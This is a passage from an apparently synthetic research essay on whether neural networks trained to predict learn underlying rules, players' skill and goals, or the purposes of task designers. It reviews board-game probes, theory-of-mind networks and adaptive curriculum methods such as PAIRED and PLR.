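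This agent played poorly in general, so its trouble with the rules is less informative. People outscored it on both kinds of board, and so did a simple program that clicks at random next to known red tiles. A second agent provides better evidence. It has a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the board and so makes relations between neighbouring tiles easier to detect. This agent outscored the simple program, and it outscored people on the control boards, but people still outscored it on the rule-built boards.

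Researchers usually test whether a network has learned a structure by scoring it on held-out examples, and the convolutional agent would probably have passed that test. But held-out boards come from the same rules as the training boards, so an agent that uses only the rules' statistical traces also does well on them. The control boards keep most of the traces but remove the rule. Agents that benefited from the rule should do worse on the control boards, but these agents did better.

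### Eight rules and one exception

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with eight rules, 800 people and agents trained for two million games. Some rules produce familiar shapes, such as rectangles and pyramids. Others are more abstract, such as the copy rule, which places a random three-by-three pattern on the board twice. Kumar and colleagues called the matched controls "metamers", a term from colour vision for lights that differ physically but look the same.

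Across all eight rules, people did better on rule-built boards than on metamers (t = 13.8, where t is the size of a difference divided by its standard error), while agents did better on metamers (t = 4.9). This interaction was the main result, and it was very large (F = 889 in the main text and 903 in the supplement). People outscored agents on rule-built boards (t = 13.2), but the agents' overall lead on metamers was not significant (t = 0.95).

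The results for single rules were less uniform:

| Rule | People did better on | LSTM agents did better on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Rule-built boards | Metamers |
| Connected loop | Rule-built boards | Metamers |
| Pyramid | Rule-built boards | Metamers |
| Symmetry | No clear difference | Metamers |
| Tree | Rule-built boards | No clear difference |
| Zigzag | Rule-built boards | No clear difference |
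| Rectangle | Rule-built boards | Rule-built boards |
| Cross | Rule-built boards | Rule-built boards |

For seven of the eight rules, having a rule behind the boards helped people more than it helped agents. The exception was the cross (two lines that meet at a tile), which helped both but helped agents more. The table also shows that the agents' advantage on metamers comes from only four of the rules. According to the main text, people did better than agents on rule-built boards for seven rules, but the supplement shows a significant lead for only five, with agents ahead on trees. So the experiment shows only that these networks missed some rules that people picked up easily, not that networks miss rules in general.

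For those rules, a further test supports the explanation based on statistical traces. Kumar and colleagues took agents trained on rule-built boards and tested them on metamers. Agents should normally do worse on unfamiliar boards, but for some of the rules they did as well or better on the metamers. Individual moves also fit this explanation. On a partly uncovered symmetrical board, the agent chose a tile that symmetry required to be blue, while most people chose one that had to be red.

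### How fair the comparison is

The controls may suit neural networks because a neural network made them. If the filling-in network's probabilities had been exact, any tile that broke the rule would have had probability zero, so a board that obeyed the rule would have kept obeying it. Boards that break the rule therefore reflect the network's errors, which may be easy for other networks to predict. This could explain why agents did better on the controls, but not why people outscored the convolutional agent on the rule-built boards.

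The matching also covers only groups of up to three tiles. A rule such as copying is itself a regularity, but it relates many tiles at once. The experiments therefore separate simple regularities from complicated ones that have a short description.

People came to the game with a lifetime's experience of lines and shapes and may have known the rules already, while the agents started from random weights. The comparison therefore can't show that people are better at learning rules from boards. The human scores are still useful because, without them, the agents' results might only have meant that rule-built boards are harder for any player.

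The networks were small, and the main one was an LSTM, an older design, with 120 units. Kumar and colleagues also tested three other designs in 2022, including transformers with two to nine layers, trained from scratch for eight million games. All three did better on metamers overall. But the LSTM typically outscored them, so the transformers may have been poor players, and their results are weak evidence of what a large current transformer would do. The number of distinct boards in training could also matter, given the diversity thresholds in regression experiments.

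A bigger limitation for the question of prediction pressure is that the agents were trained to win a game, not to predict tiles. The game penalises a player only for the blue tiles it uncovers, whereas log loss penalises every misplaced probability. The closest thing to a predictor in these experiments is the filling-in network. It was trained only to predict tiles on boards built from the rules, and in the 2020 study it was right about 99% of the time, but it still produced boards that broke the rules. This is limited direct evidence that a network can predict accurately without fully learning a rule, although the sampling started from random boards unlike any in its training.

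### Training on descriptions and programs

A different training signal can bring agents closer to human behaviour. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) built four-by-four boards from people's expectations instead of a fixed rule. Each participant guessed the colour of a covered tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board, and the resulting board went to the next participant. People did better on these boards than on control boards made by a network, while a plain agent again did better on the controls.

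The experimenters then trained agents to play while also predicting a numerical summary of the hidden board. The effect depended on where the summary came from:

- People's descriptions in English, which often mentioned lines, shapes or letters. These agents did better on people's boards than on the controls, as people do.
- Automatic descriptions in English that listed the row and column of every red tile. These agents did better on the controls.
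- Programs for drawing the board, written by a system called DreamCoder that turns frequently reused steps into new commands. These agents also did better on people's boards.
- Programs from the same system without the new commands. These agents showed no significant difference.

The use of English can't have been the cause, because the literal descriptions were also in English and passed through the same language model. The two successful sources have abstraction in common. A phrase like "U shape" and a reusable command that draws a U both shorten the description, and the boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs.

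This suggests that a system trained without language could still acquire some human-like abstractions if something in its training rewards short programs. But the plain agents didn't learn such abstractions by playing. The experimenters supplied the programs as targets and chose the basic commands, which move a pen around the board. Excluding human text therefore removes one source of abstractions, but it doesn't guarantee that a domain-restricted system will lack them. These abstractions also only describe what is on a board and don't explain why anyone would put it there.

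### Orbits without a law of gravity

Another way to separate a rule from its traces is to give a trained model a little data on a new task that the rule would make easy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

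Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had organised its predictions around this law should need little further training to output forces. Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

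Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model might instead encode about as much as it needs to predict what comes next. They trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. Even when a reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal next moves as the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed partly because of how the experiment presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with its own random code, so the codes for neighbouring positions were unrelated when training began. Liu and colleagues found that the codes still formed a poor map of space after training, and a model without a good map can't work out distances reliably, let alone forces. They replaced the bins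 with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. With a long context, their transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

Prediction can therefore lead a network to the underlying law, but good predictions of orbits don't show that it has. Whether the network learned the ellipse or the force depended on how much of the past it could use. Liu and colleagues knew to limit this because, under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next. It is much less clear what limit would lead a network to learn a designer's goal rather than a rule about walls and routes.

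### Recognising who wrote the question

Networks can also pick up traces of the people who write tasks. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) used BERT, a language model already trained on human text, to study three collections of test questions. Paid online workers, known as annotators, wrote the questions, so they are the designers here.

Telling the model who had written each question raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. Geva and colleagues also trained the model to identify the writer of each question. It scored 0.76 to 0.91 out of 1 for the five most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA, on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications, but below 0.5 for the most prolific writers of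 MNLI.

The model needed separate training to recognise the annotators, so this doesn't mean that it had learned them instead of the task. Better evidence comes from models trained only to answer the questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points when the test questions came from groups of five workers who had written none of the training questions. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. Moving a small share of a prolific worker's questions into the training set raised accuracy on that worker's other questions by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy, but it made little difference on MNLI. MNLI has about 400,000 examples from 380 people, while OpenBookQA has 5,457 from 84. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of authors made models less dependent on any one author.

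A designer's habits can help a network predict the answers as well as the questions. But the workers within each collection followed the same brief, so the gain came mostly from their style rather than the goal. BERT had also been trained earlier on human text, which gave it an advantage that a domain-restricted system lacks.

### From a missed rule to a missed goal

A network that has learned only that red tiles tend to touch has little information from which to infer why someone arranged them that way. The agents' failures with copying and symmetry therefore make it less likely that similar networks trained on similar boards would represent a goal behind the rule.

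These experiments don't rule out that learning to predict designed tasks could lead a network to represent the designer's goals. No goal guided the choice of one board over another, so the agents had none to find. A goal may also be easier to represent than the rule that serves it. Someone who has tried a few of the team's puzzles may gather that the team wants them to be hard without being able to say how it makes them, and a network could likewise encode "the obvious strategy fails" without encoding the exact procedure. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were not claiming networks can't learn such rules, and the dispute over orbits shows how much a change of set-up can alter what a network learns.

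## Models trained on records of play and movement

Records of behaviour, unlike the rule-built boards, usually come from agents with goals. A chess player wants to win and a pedestrian wants to get somewhere. These goals influence every move or step but don't appear in the record. If a network learns them from the record alone, then training on prediction can teach a network latent facts about agents without ordinary language.

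### Strength of play in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of moves in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. They started from random weights and had no information about the board or the rules. The smaller network had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million.

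Lichess also records the players' Elo ratings, which Karvonen withheld from training and used for testing. A linear probe on the larger network's activations between turns 25 and 35 distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Training added about 21 percentage points to the 69.3% that the same kind of probe reached on an untrained network, whose random weights still preserve some information about the moves.

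Leaving out the players in between made the test easier. When Karvonen trained a probe to estimate exact ratings instead, it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate would usually be close.

To test whether the networks use this information, Karvonen averaged their activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a skill vector, which an experimenter can add to or subtract from a network's activations while it plays. The networks played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began normally and others with 20 random moves. Draws count as half a win.

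| | 25 million parameters | 50 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill probe, trained network | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Skill probe, untrained network | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Win rate from a normal start | 49.6% | 69.6% |
| – with the skill vector added | 54.8% | 72.3% |
| – with the skill vector subtracted | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Win rate after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 16.7% |
| – with the skill vector added | 31.3% | 43.2% |
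| – with the skill vector subtracted | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that random openings look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak play. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. If this explanation is right, the network uses a player's strength the way an ideal predictor would use the authorship of Ana's and Ben's puzzles. Early bad moves make later bad moves more probable because the same person probably made both. The network would then have learned, without labels, a variable that identifies the source of the moves.

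I wouldn't put much weight on the 99.4%, because the probe had only two answers to choose from and a random opening looks even less like expert play. The network might also have played badly because the positions were unfamiliar, but that probably wasn't the whole problem, since a skill vector taken from ordinary games restored so much of its ability. This experiment can't show whether the vector represents "a strong player" or only "good moves".

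Both networks trained on the same games for the same number of passes, so comparing them isolates the effect of size, specifically depth. After random openings, the skill vector raised the larger network's win rate by 26.5 points and the smaller one's by 15.6. Karvonen suggests that the larger network had more latent ability to recover. This fits the figures, since each network recovered about half of the gap between its unmodified win rates with and without random openings. The larger network was clearly better at chess, but there is little sign that it was better at judging players, because the two networks' skill probes differed by only two points. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

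### Othello games with nobody behind them

Karvonen's work built on an experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello in which a program had picked legal moves at random. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still just 0.02% when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the network can't have been repeating memorised games.

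A probe with one hidden layer recovered the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to flip the colour of one disc in the probe's output, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

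But no player chose the moves in these games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the program chose uniformly at random among the legal moves. If eight moves are legal, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1/8 and has a loss of 3 bits, whatever happened earlier in the game. Knowing the board improves predictions because the board determines which moves are legal. Once a network represents the board, modelling somebody choosing the moves would not improve its predictions further.

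The chess and Othello results fit the idea that networks learn whichever latent variables help them predict, but they aren't a controlled comparison because the games differ. A better test would train Karvonen's network on random legal chess games, then use the same probe to look for player skill while the network processes human games. Such a network would presumably track the board, and features of the board, such as an undefended queen, are evidence of the players' skill. If the probe did nearly as well as before, much of its original 90.5% accuracy would come from the network representing positions rather than players.

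Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from Othello championships, whose players presumably wanted to win. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the probe's error on the board was at least 9.4%. Karvonen suspected that this was too little data. The chess networks trained on about 120 times as many human games, and linear probes identified the contents of a square with over 99% accuracy. This supports Karvonen's suspicion, although the change of game complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues didn't check whether the network represented anything about the championship players.

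### A network that receives the rating

Maia-2 is a chess network that predicts the move a human of a given strength would make, including mistakes. Its inputs are the position and both players' ratings, which are sorted into 11 categories. It doesn't need to infer either player's strength, so results about it can't show that a network would learn to do so.

Models trained on records of play can show how a network uses a fact it has about a player. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They varied only the rating for each position and trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

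So the network still encoded the threat when it predicted a weak player's failure to respond to it. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, training a separate version for each concept. In the lowest band of ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating, the share still reached 80.0%.

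These figures apply to positions selected because the network could already solve them at a high rating. The improvement was also narrow: a layer retrained for one concept mostly did worse than the original layer on positions that involved other concepts. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show where the rating normally takes effect. But the result is consistent with the games with random openings, in which Karvonen's networks also had ability that they weren't using. A variable for a puzzle's designer could similarly change a network's predictions while leaving its representation of each map almost the same. Probes for facts about the maps would then fail to detect the variable.

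### Inferring what an agent wants

Skill is how well somebody pursues a goal. Earlier methods for inferring the goal itself from behaviour relied on hand-built models of how a roughly rational agent plans. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn models of agents from examples. "Theory of mind" is the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet processes records of artificial agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. In the experiments on goals, each agent strongly preferred one object and planned the best route to it. ToMnet predicted an agent's behaviour in a new grid from records of that agent in earlier ones.

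In one version, ToMnet had to compress everything about the earlier grids into two numbers. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted these numbers for 100 agents, they could see at once which object each agent preferred. The network had no access to the agents' preferences. Its training targets included the object each agent would eventually take, which is almost the same as its preference, but the preferences were just as visible when the network predicted only the next step.

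This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that prediction alone can produce a representation of an agent's goal. Another experiment provides some evidence that ToMnet represented more than a habit, such as tending to end up at the pink object. A fifth of the agents in it received a large penalty for every step and so usually took whatever was nearest. ToMnet's predictions depended on how far an agent had travelled as well as on which object it took. If an agent had made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere in a new grid. If an agent had taken the green object by a short route, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take something close by.

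However, ToMnet's design supplies part of the answer. The training program groups the records by agent, and a separate part of the network, the "character net", passes on only a summary of the agent. The equivalent for the puzzle network would be to group the maps by the person who drew them and reserve a place for a description of that person. The network learns what to put in the summary, but its design already assumes that each agent has a lasting character to summarise. Karvonen's networks had no place reserved for a description of the player.

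The summary was also harder to interpret in a more complicated task, where the agents were themselves trained neural networks. Good predictions now required more than two numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could see little structure in a summary of eight numbers. When they added a penalty on the amount of information in the summary, two dimensions separated three types of agent, and two others separated the agents by preferred object. The summary also distinguished agents that followed walls on the left from agents that followed them on the right, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. It therefore contained habits, such as following walls on the left, as well as goals.

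Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether ToMnet could account for an agent's false beliefs by swapping objects while the agent was looking elsewhere. ToMnet correctly predicted, in most cases, that the agent would act as if nothing had moved. It did this without training on belief labels, even when its training included no swaps. But it didn't learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view, so it may have learned only that distant changes matter less. The researchers had to train ToMnet on beliefs reported by the agents before it could output those beliefs itself.

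ToMnet also used a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger's objection that ToMnet took 32 million samples to match the goal inference of a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned this way would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The 32 million isn't a measured minimum, because it comes from a setting of 2 million training steps with 16 examples each, which Rabinowitz and colleagues used for all but the simplest experiment. Still, it is 640 times the number of puzzles in the stream of fifty thousand maps.

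### Goals supplied as labels

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian picks an activity, such as getting food, then chooses one of four places for it, avoiding any it believes are closed, and takes a nearly shortest route there. The network has to identify which of 24 places a pedestrian is walking to, given part of the walk and records of the same pedestrian's earlier walks.

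When the network received half of the walk, it was right 36.32% of the time for agents it had trained on and 36.11% for new agents. With the whole walk, these figures rose to 55.56% and 56.88%. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

The higher figures are less informative because a complete walk includes its destination, so reading off the last position should nearly always give the answer. Doering and colleagues explain that their network averages over all the positions in the walk, which dilutes the last one. The similar scores for known and new agents may hide some loss of accuracy, because the new agents were apparently easier to predict. At the halfway point, a comparison method with built-in knowledge of how the pedestrians choose routes scored 34.8% on known agents and 40.4% on new ones.

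During training, this network received the correct desires, beliefs and destination for every walk. Its architecture also let the part that predicts the destination use the earlier walks only through the predicted desires and beliefs. So the network represents desires because its designers gave it labels for them and built a part to represent them, and its accuracy is almost no evidence of whether learning to predict would have produced the same representation on its own. Doering and colleagues do not claim that a network could identify these mental states without supervision.

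The comparison models are more useful here. All were trained on the correct destinations but differed in what else they received. The table shows their accuracy on pedestrians whose combinations of false beliefs didn't occur in training.

| Model | Quarter of walk: known / new agents | Half of walk: known / new agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current walk only | 12.50% / 10.35% | 25.83% / 27.50% |
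| Earlier walks added | 17.36% / 15.35% | 26.32% / 28.26% |
| Labels for desires and beliefs added | 16.25% / 17.50% | 28.47% / 28.82% |
| Prediction forced through desires and beliefs | 19.44% / 17.29% | 34.38% / 37.99% |

Without any labels for desires or beliefs, the earlier walks added five points after a quarter of the current walk and less than one point after half. This would be expected if the network inferred something about a pedestrian's preferences and relied on it until the current walk revealed the destination. The gain is small, but the training set was also small, with 2,040 walks by 15 agents. The last model's advantage is less certain than the table suggests, because in a separate check with five training runs per model, the version that wasn't forced to use desires and beliefs did better, at 25.3% against 19.6%.

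When Doering and colleagues removed the part of the network that represents the pedestrians' beliefs, its accuracy on destinations changed by less than one point. At most five of the 24 places were ever believed closed, so a false belief seldom changed where anybody went. Beliefs helped cause the pedestrians' behaviour, but representing them would have done very little to improve the predictions of a network trained only on destinations. Similarly, a designer's purpose could shape a set of puzzles even if representing it would barely improve a network's predictions.

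### Players and designers

Chess players of every strength generally want to win, so in Karvonen's data skill varies from game to game while the goal stays the same. As with a single fixed designer, a network has nothing to infer about the goal from the moves so far, though it might still store the goal in its weights.

ToMnet's agents have different goals, but they are players rather than designers. The researchers designed the grids, using a program that placed walls and objects at random. ToMnet receives each grid as an input and is never trained to predict where the walls are. The same is true of the positions given to Maia-2. Both systems are trained to predict only the agent's behaviour, so representing a designer's purpose would not improve their predictions, even if that purpose were very definite.

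These records also meet the conditions of the argument from text much better than a single team's puzzles do. A large collection of games has many players of different strengths. Each game is a separate document, so the order of the games doesn't matter, and a player's strength persists through the game and affects every move. The puzzle team has one unchanging purpose, which affects only the choice of maps. The positive results for players are therefore what we would expect from the argument from text, and they give no reason to expect the same for a single designer.

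A variant of ToMnet could test whether a network learns to represent designers' goals. The agents would build grids instead of walking through them. Some would make the route to an object hard to find, and others would make it easy. The network would process a few grids by one builder and predict that builder's next grid wall by wall. If its summary revealed the builders' aims as clearly as the original summary revealed the walkers' preferences, that would be evidence that predicting designs can teach a network to represent designers' goals. The evidence would still be limited to networks with a part reserved for representing the designer.

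## Curricula and environment generators that react to the learner

The result that a network has nothing to infer when there is only one designer holds only if the tasks are independent once the designer is known. A reactive designer breaks that assumption, because each new task depends on how the learner did on earlier ones. If a teacher sets a harder puzzle after every success, the last puzzle and its outcome help predict the next one, even with only one teacher.

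Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, write this as a loop of two updates:

- w_{k+1} = U(w_k; D_k)
- p_{k+1} = C(p_k, H_{k+1})

Here w_k is the learner's weights in round k, p_k is the task distribution, and D_k is the experience the learner collects on tasks from p_k. H is the training history, such as the learner's success rates. U is the learning rule and C is the curriculum rule. p_k never changes with a fixed generator, but with a reactive one the same C produces different tasks for different learners. A network that had only memorised how common each task was would predict tasks badly if another learner took over, whereas one that had learned C could apply it to the new learner's results.

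### A generator rewarded for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted training environments that were hard but possible, without a person having to specify them. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. A generator builds mazes, and two agents try to solve them. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Each round has four steps:

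1. The generator places an agent, an exit and up to 50 blocks of wall on a grid with 169 free cells.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program calculates the regret, which is the antagonist's return (its total reward) minus the protagonist's. To reduce noise, it uses the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts all three networks. The generator and the antagonist earn more for higher regret, and the protagonist earns more for lower regret. In some of the experiments, the two agents simply earned the maze's own reward for reaching the exit.

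A generator that earned reward whenever the protagonist failed could wall off the exit. Under PAIRED this earns nothing, because the antagonist fails too. Regret also favours the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't solve. The reward for reaching the exit falls from 1 to 0.1 as the agent uses up its time. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.82 for a maze it solves in 50 steps and 0.46 for one it solves in 150. If the protagonist fails both, the first maze gives more regret. This rewards the generator for starting with simple mazes and making them harder as the protagonist improves.

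PAIRED agents solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials. Agents whose generator was trained only to minimise their reward solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never solved it. On another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents never succeeded.

These mazes have a definite purpose, but the protagonist gets little opportunity to infer it. It receives a five-by-five patch of the maze and the direction it is facing, with no information about the antagonist. The generator doesn't receive a record of the protagonist's play either. Its inputs are the maze so far, the current step number and some random numbers. It reacts only when training changes its weights, after 30 parallel workers have collected a batch of episodes, so solving one maze has no effect on the next between those updates.

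### Replay, mutation and a large adaptive curriculum

Later methods often react by selecting tasks instead of training a generator. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), or PLR, scores each level the agent has attempted, based on the latest attempt. The probability of repeating a level depends partly on its score and partly on how long ago the agent last played it, and PLR updates these probabilities after every episode. One common score, positive value loss, roughly estimates regret by adding up the amounts by which the agent did better than it had predicted.

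ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds mutation. According to the survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), it makes small changes to a level, such as changing individual tiles, and filters the edited levels by the regret they produce in the agent. It edited some levels up to 40 times. In one series, lava gradually surrounded the agent until the only way out was down and to the right. The series looks like a planned lesson, but ACCEL produced it through small edits and filtering.

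In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used a version of PLR to train an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds. Each task has a goal, which AdA receives as an input, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear and leave a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment.

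The larger of two task pools contained 25 billion tasks. The training program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. It either trained AdA on an archived task or tried out a new one. If the new task had higher estimated regret than the lowest-ranked task in the archive, it replaced that task. The selected tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although the program didn't select for complexity directly.

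AdA did much better with this curriculum than with tasks drawn uniformly from the pool. On 30 new tasks written by people, it improved from one trial to the next about as quickly as human players. Larger networks adapted better and gained more from the larger pool. So data, diversity and capacity all helped AdA work out the hidden rules of a task, which is a different skill from working out why the curriculum chose that task.

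### When a short rule predicts everything

Suppose a generator sets puzzles at numbered levels. It raises the level by one after three successes in a row at the current level, and lowers it by one after a failure. A learner might have this record:

| Puzzle | Level | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | Success |
| 2 | 5 | Success |
| 3 | 5 | Success |
| 4 | 6 | Success |
| 5 | 6 | Failure |
| 6 | 5 | Success |
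| 7 | 5 | Success |
| 8 | 5 | Failure |

The ninth puzzle will be at level 4. A network only needs to remember the current level and the number of successes since the level last changed to predict every level with certainty and so have zero loss on the levels.

A network that ignores the outcomes does much worse. If the learner succeeds 80% of the time, the level rises after about 21% of puzzles, falls after 20% and stays the same after 59%. A network that predicts from these frequencies alone has a loss of about 1.4 bits per puzzle, so learning the rule would reduce its loss considerably.

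The network is under no such pressure to learn the rule's purpose. The rule tends to keep the learner at levels where it succeeds about 79% of the time, because the probability of three successes in a row is then about one half. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted puzzles neither too easy nor too hard. But a rule requiring two or four successes would fit that aim just as well, so a network that represented the aim would still need the rule to predict the level. Once it had the rule, representing the aim would not improve its predictions.

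Some real curricula use rules about this short. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on problems from 400 programs, for tasks such as sorting and Sudoku. When a model has made enough attempts at a program's current top difficulty level and got at least 90% of them right, the top level rises by one. Zeng and colleagues wanted the model to sort arrays by reasoning, even though running a sorting program would be easier, much as a teacher has pupils multiply by hand. This teaching purpose influenced which programs they wrote, but predicting the top level doesn't require knowing it. Knowing it doesn't help predict which program comes next either, because that choice is uniformly random. Encoding the choice takes log2(400), or about 8.6 bits, whatever the network knows about the researchers.

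RLVE never lowers the top difficulty level, so its rule is hard to distinguish from a fixed schedule. If a model improves steadily, the level rises under both. In *MAESTRO* (2025), difficulty rose by about 0.05 to 0.10 after performance improved and fell by similar amounts after it dropped, changing every two or three episodes. This is much better evidence that the tasks depend on the learner. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the general case, in which a learner's own actions cause some of the changes in its data and outside forces cause the rest.

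### When the generator searches for weaknesses

Now suppose that the generator looks for the learner's weaknesses by always choosing whichever of eight skills has the lowest recent success rate. The short rule "pick the lowest" still predicts every choice, and adding that the generator aims to expose weaknesses does not improve the predictions.

*DeliveryGym* (2026) uses a curriculum broadly of this kind, which measures an agent's skills at simulated delivery work and directs practice at the weak ones. After 100 updates, the agent's income was 18% higher than with uniform practice, 14% higher than with random targets and 10% higher than with targets fixed at the start. The random and fixed versions had the same share of targeted practice, so the advantage over them came from following the agent's weaknesses as they changed. This is good evidence that reacting to the agent helps it learn,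 but the experiment didn't test whether the agent represented how the curriculum reacted.

A goal model becomes useful when the generator builds whole maps and keeps finding new weaknesses. For example, if the learner tends to turn left at junctions, the generator might put dead ends on the left. Once the learner loses this habit, the generator might find that the learner forgets keys when they are out of sight. A network without a goal model needs a new rule for each weakness. If every rule takes 40 bits, seven rules take 280 bits and eight take 320.

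The alternative is to model the generator as picking the solvable maps that this learner handles worst. Suppose this model takes 300 bits, including a way to estimate how the learner would do on a given map. It is then shorter than the separate rules once there are eight or more weaknesses to describe. It also predicts how the generator will respond to a weakness it has never exploited, which the separate rules can't do. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier examples of description length.

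Modeling the learner would probably take up much of the 300 bits. If the same network predicts and solves the maps, it has to represent its own likely mistakes. It might be able to reuse the mechanisms it already uses to solve maps, so that the goal model would need fewer bits, but none of these experiments tested that.

PAIRED's generator seems easier to describe by its objective than by its mechanism, since the mechanism is a long list of weights and the objective, regret, is one subtraction. The generator designs the environments, but Dennis and colleagues designed the generator, and they wanted an agent that copes with unfamiliar environments. A network that represented regret would not necessarily represent that goal.

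A curriculum's scoring formula may not select the tasks its designer wanted, and in that case prediction favours learning the formula. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran PLR on simulated physics tasks and measured the learnability of the levels it selected, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the level. Learnability is highest when p is one half, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to levels with low learnability. A network would have predicted these choices well if it had learned the scoring formula, but badly if its predictions relied on the curriculum choosing useful lessons.

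This problem extends beyond PLR. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They propose a better estimate, which would bring the generator's choices closer to its intended goal.

### What the learner needs in order to benefit

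A reactive generator gives the learner a reason to model it only under certain conditions:

- The learner has memory that lasts from one task to the next.
- Its objective includes predicting the next task or influencing it.
- The generator reacts quickly enough for the learner to connect its own behaviour with the change in tasks.

AdA's memory lasts through as many as six trials of one task in training, but the program clears it before the next task, so AdA can't compare the curriculum's successive choices within its memory. Training continues to adjust AdA's weights, which can adapt to a gradual change in the tasks without representing what causes the change. AdA's training includes some prediction, but only of rewards, values and actions a few steps ahead.

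Self-play between language models provides more of what a learner would need. A proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts each one several times. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward scheme in which the proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate on tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75. *CompassPlay*'s own method instead rewards the proposer for the direction in which a task changes the solver.

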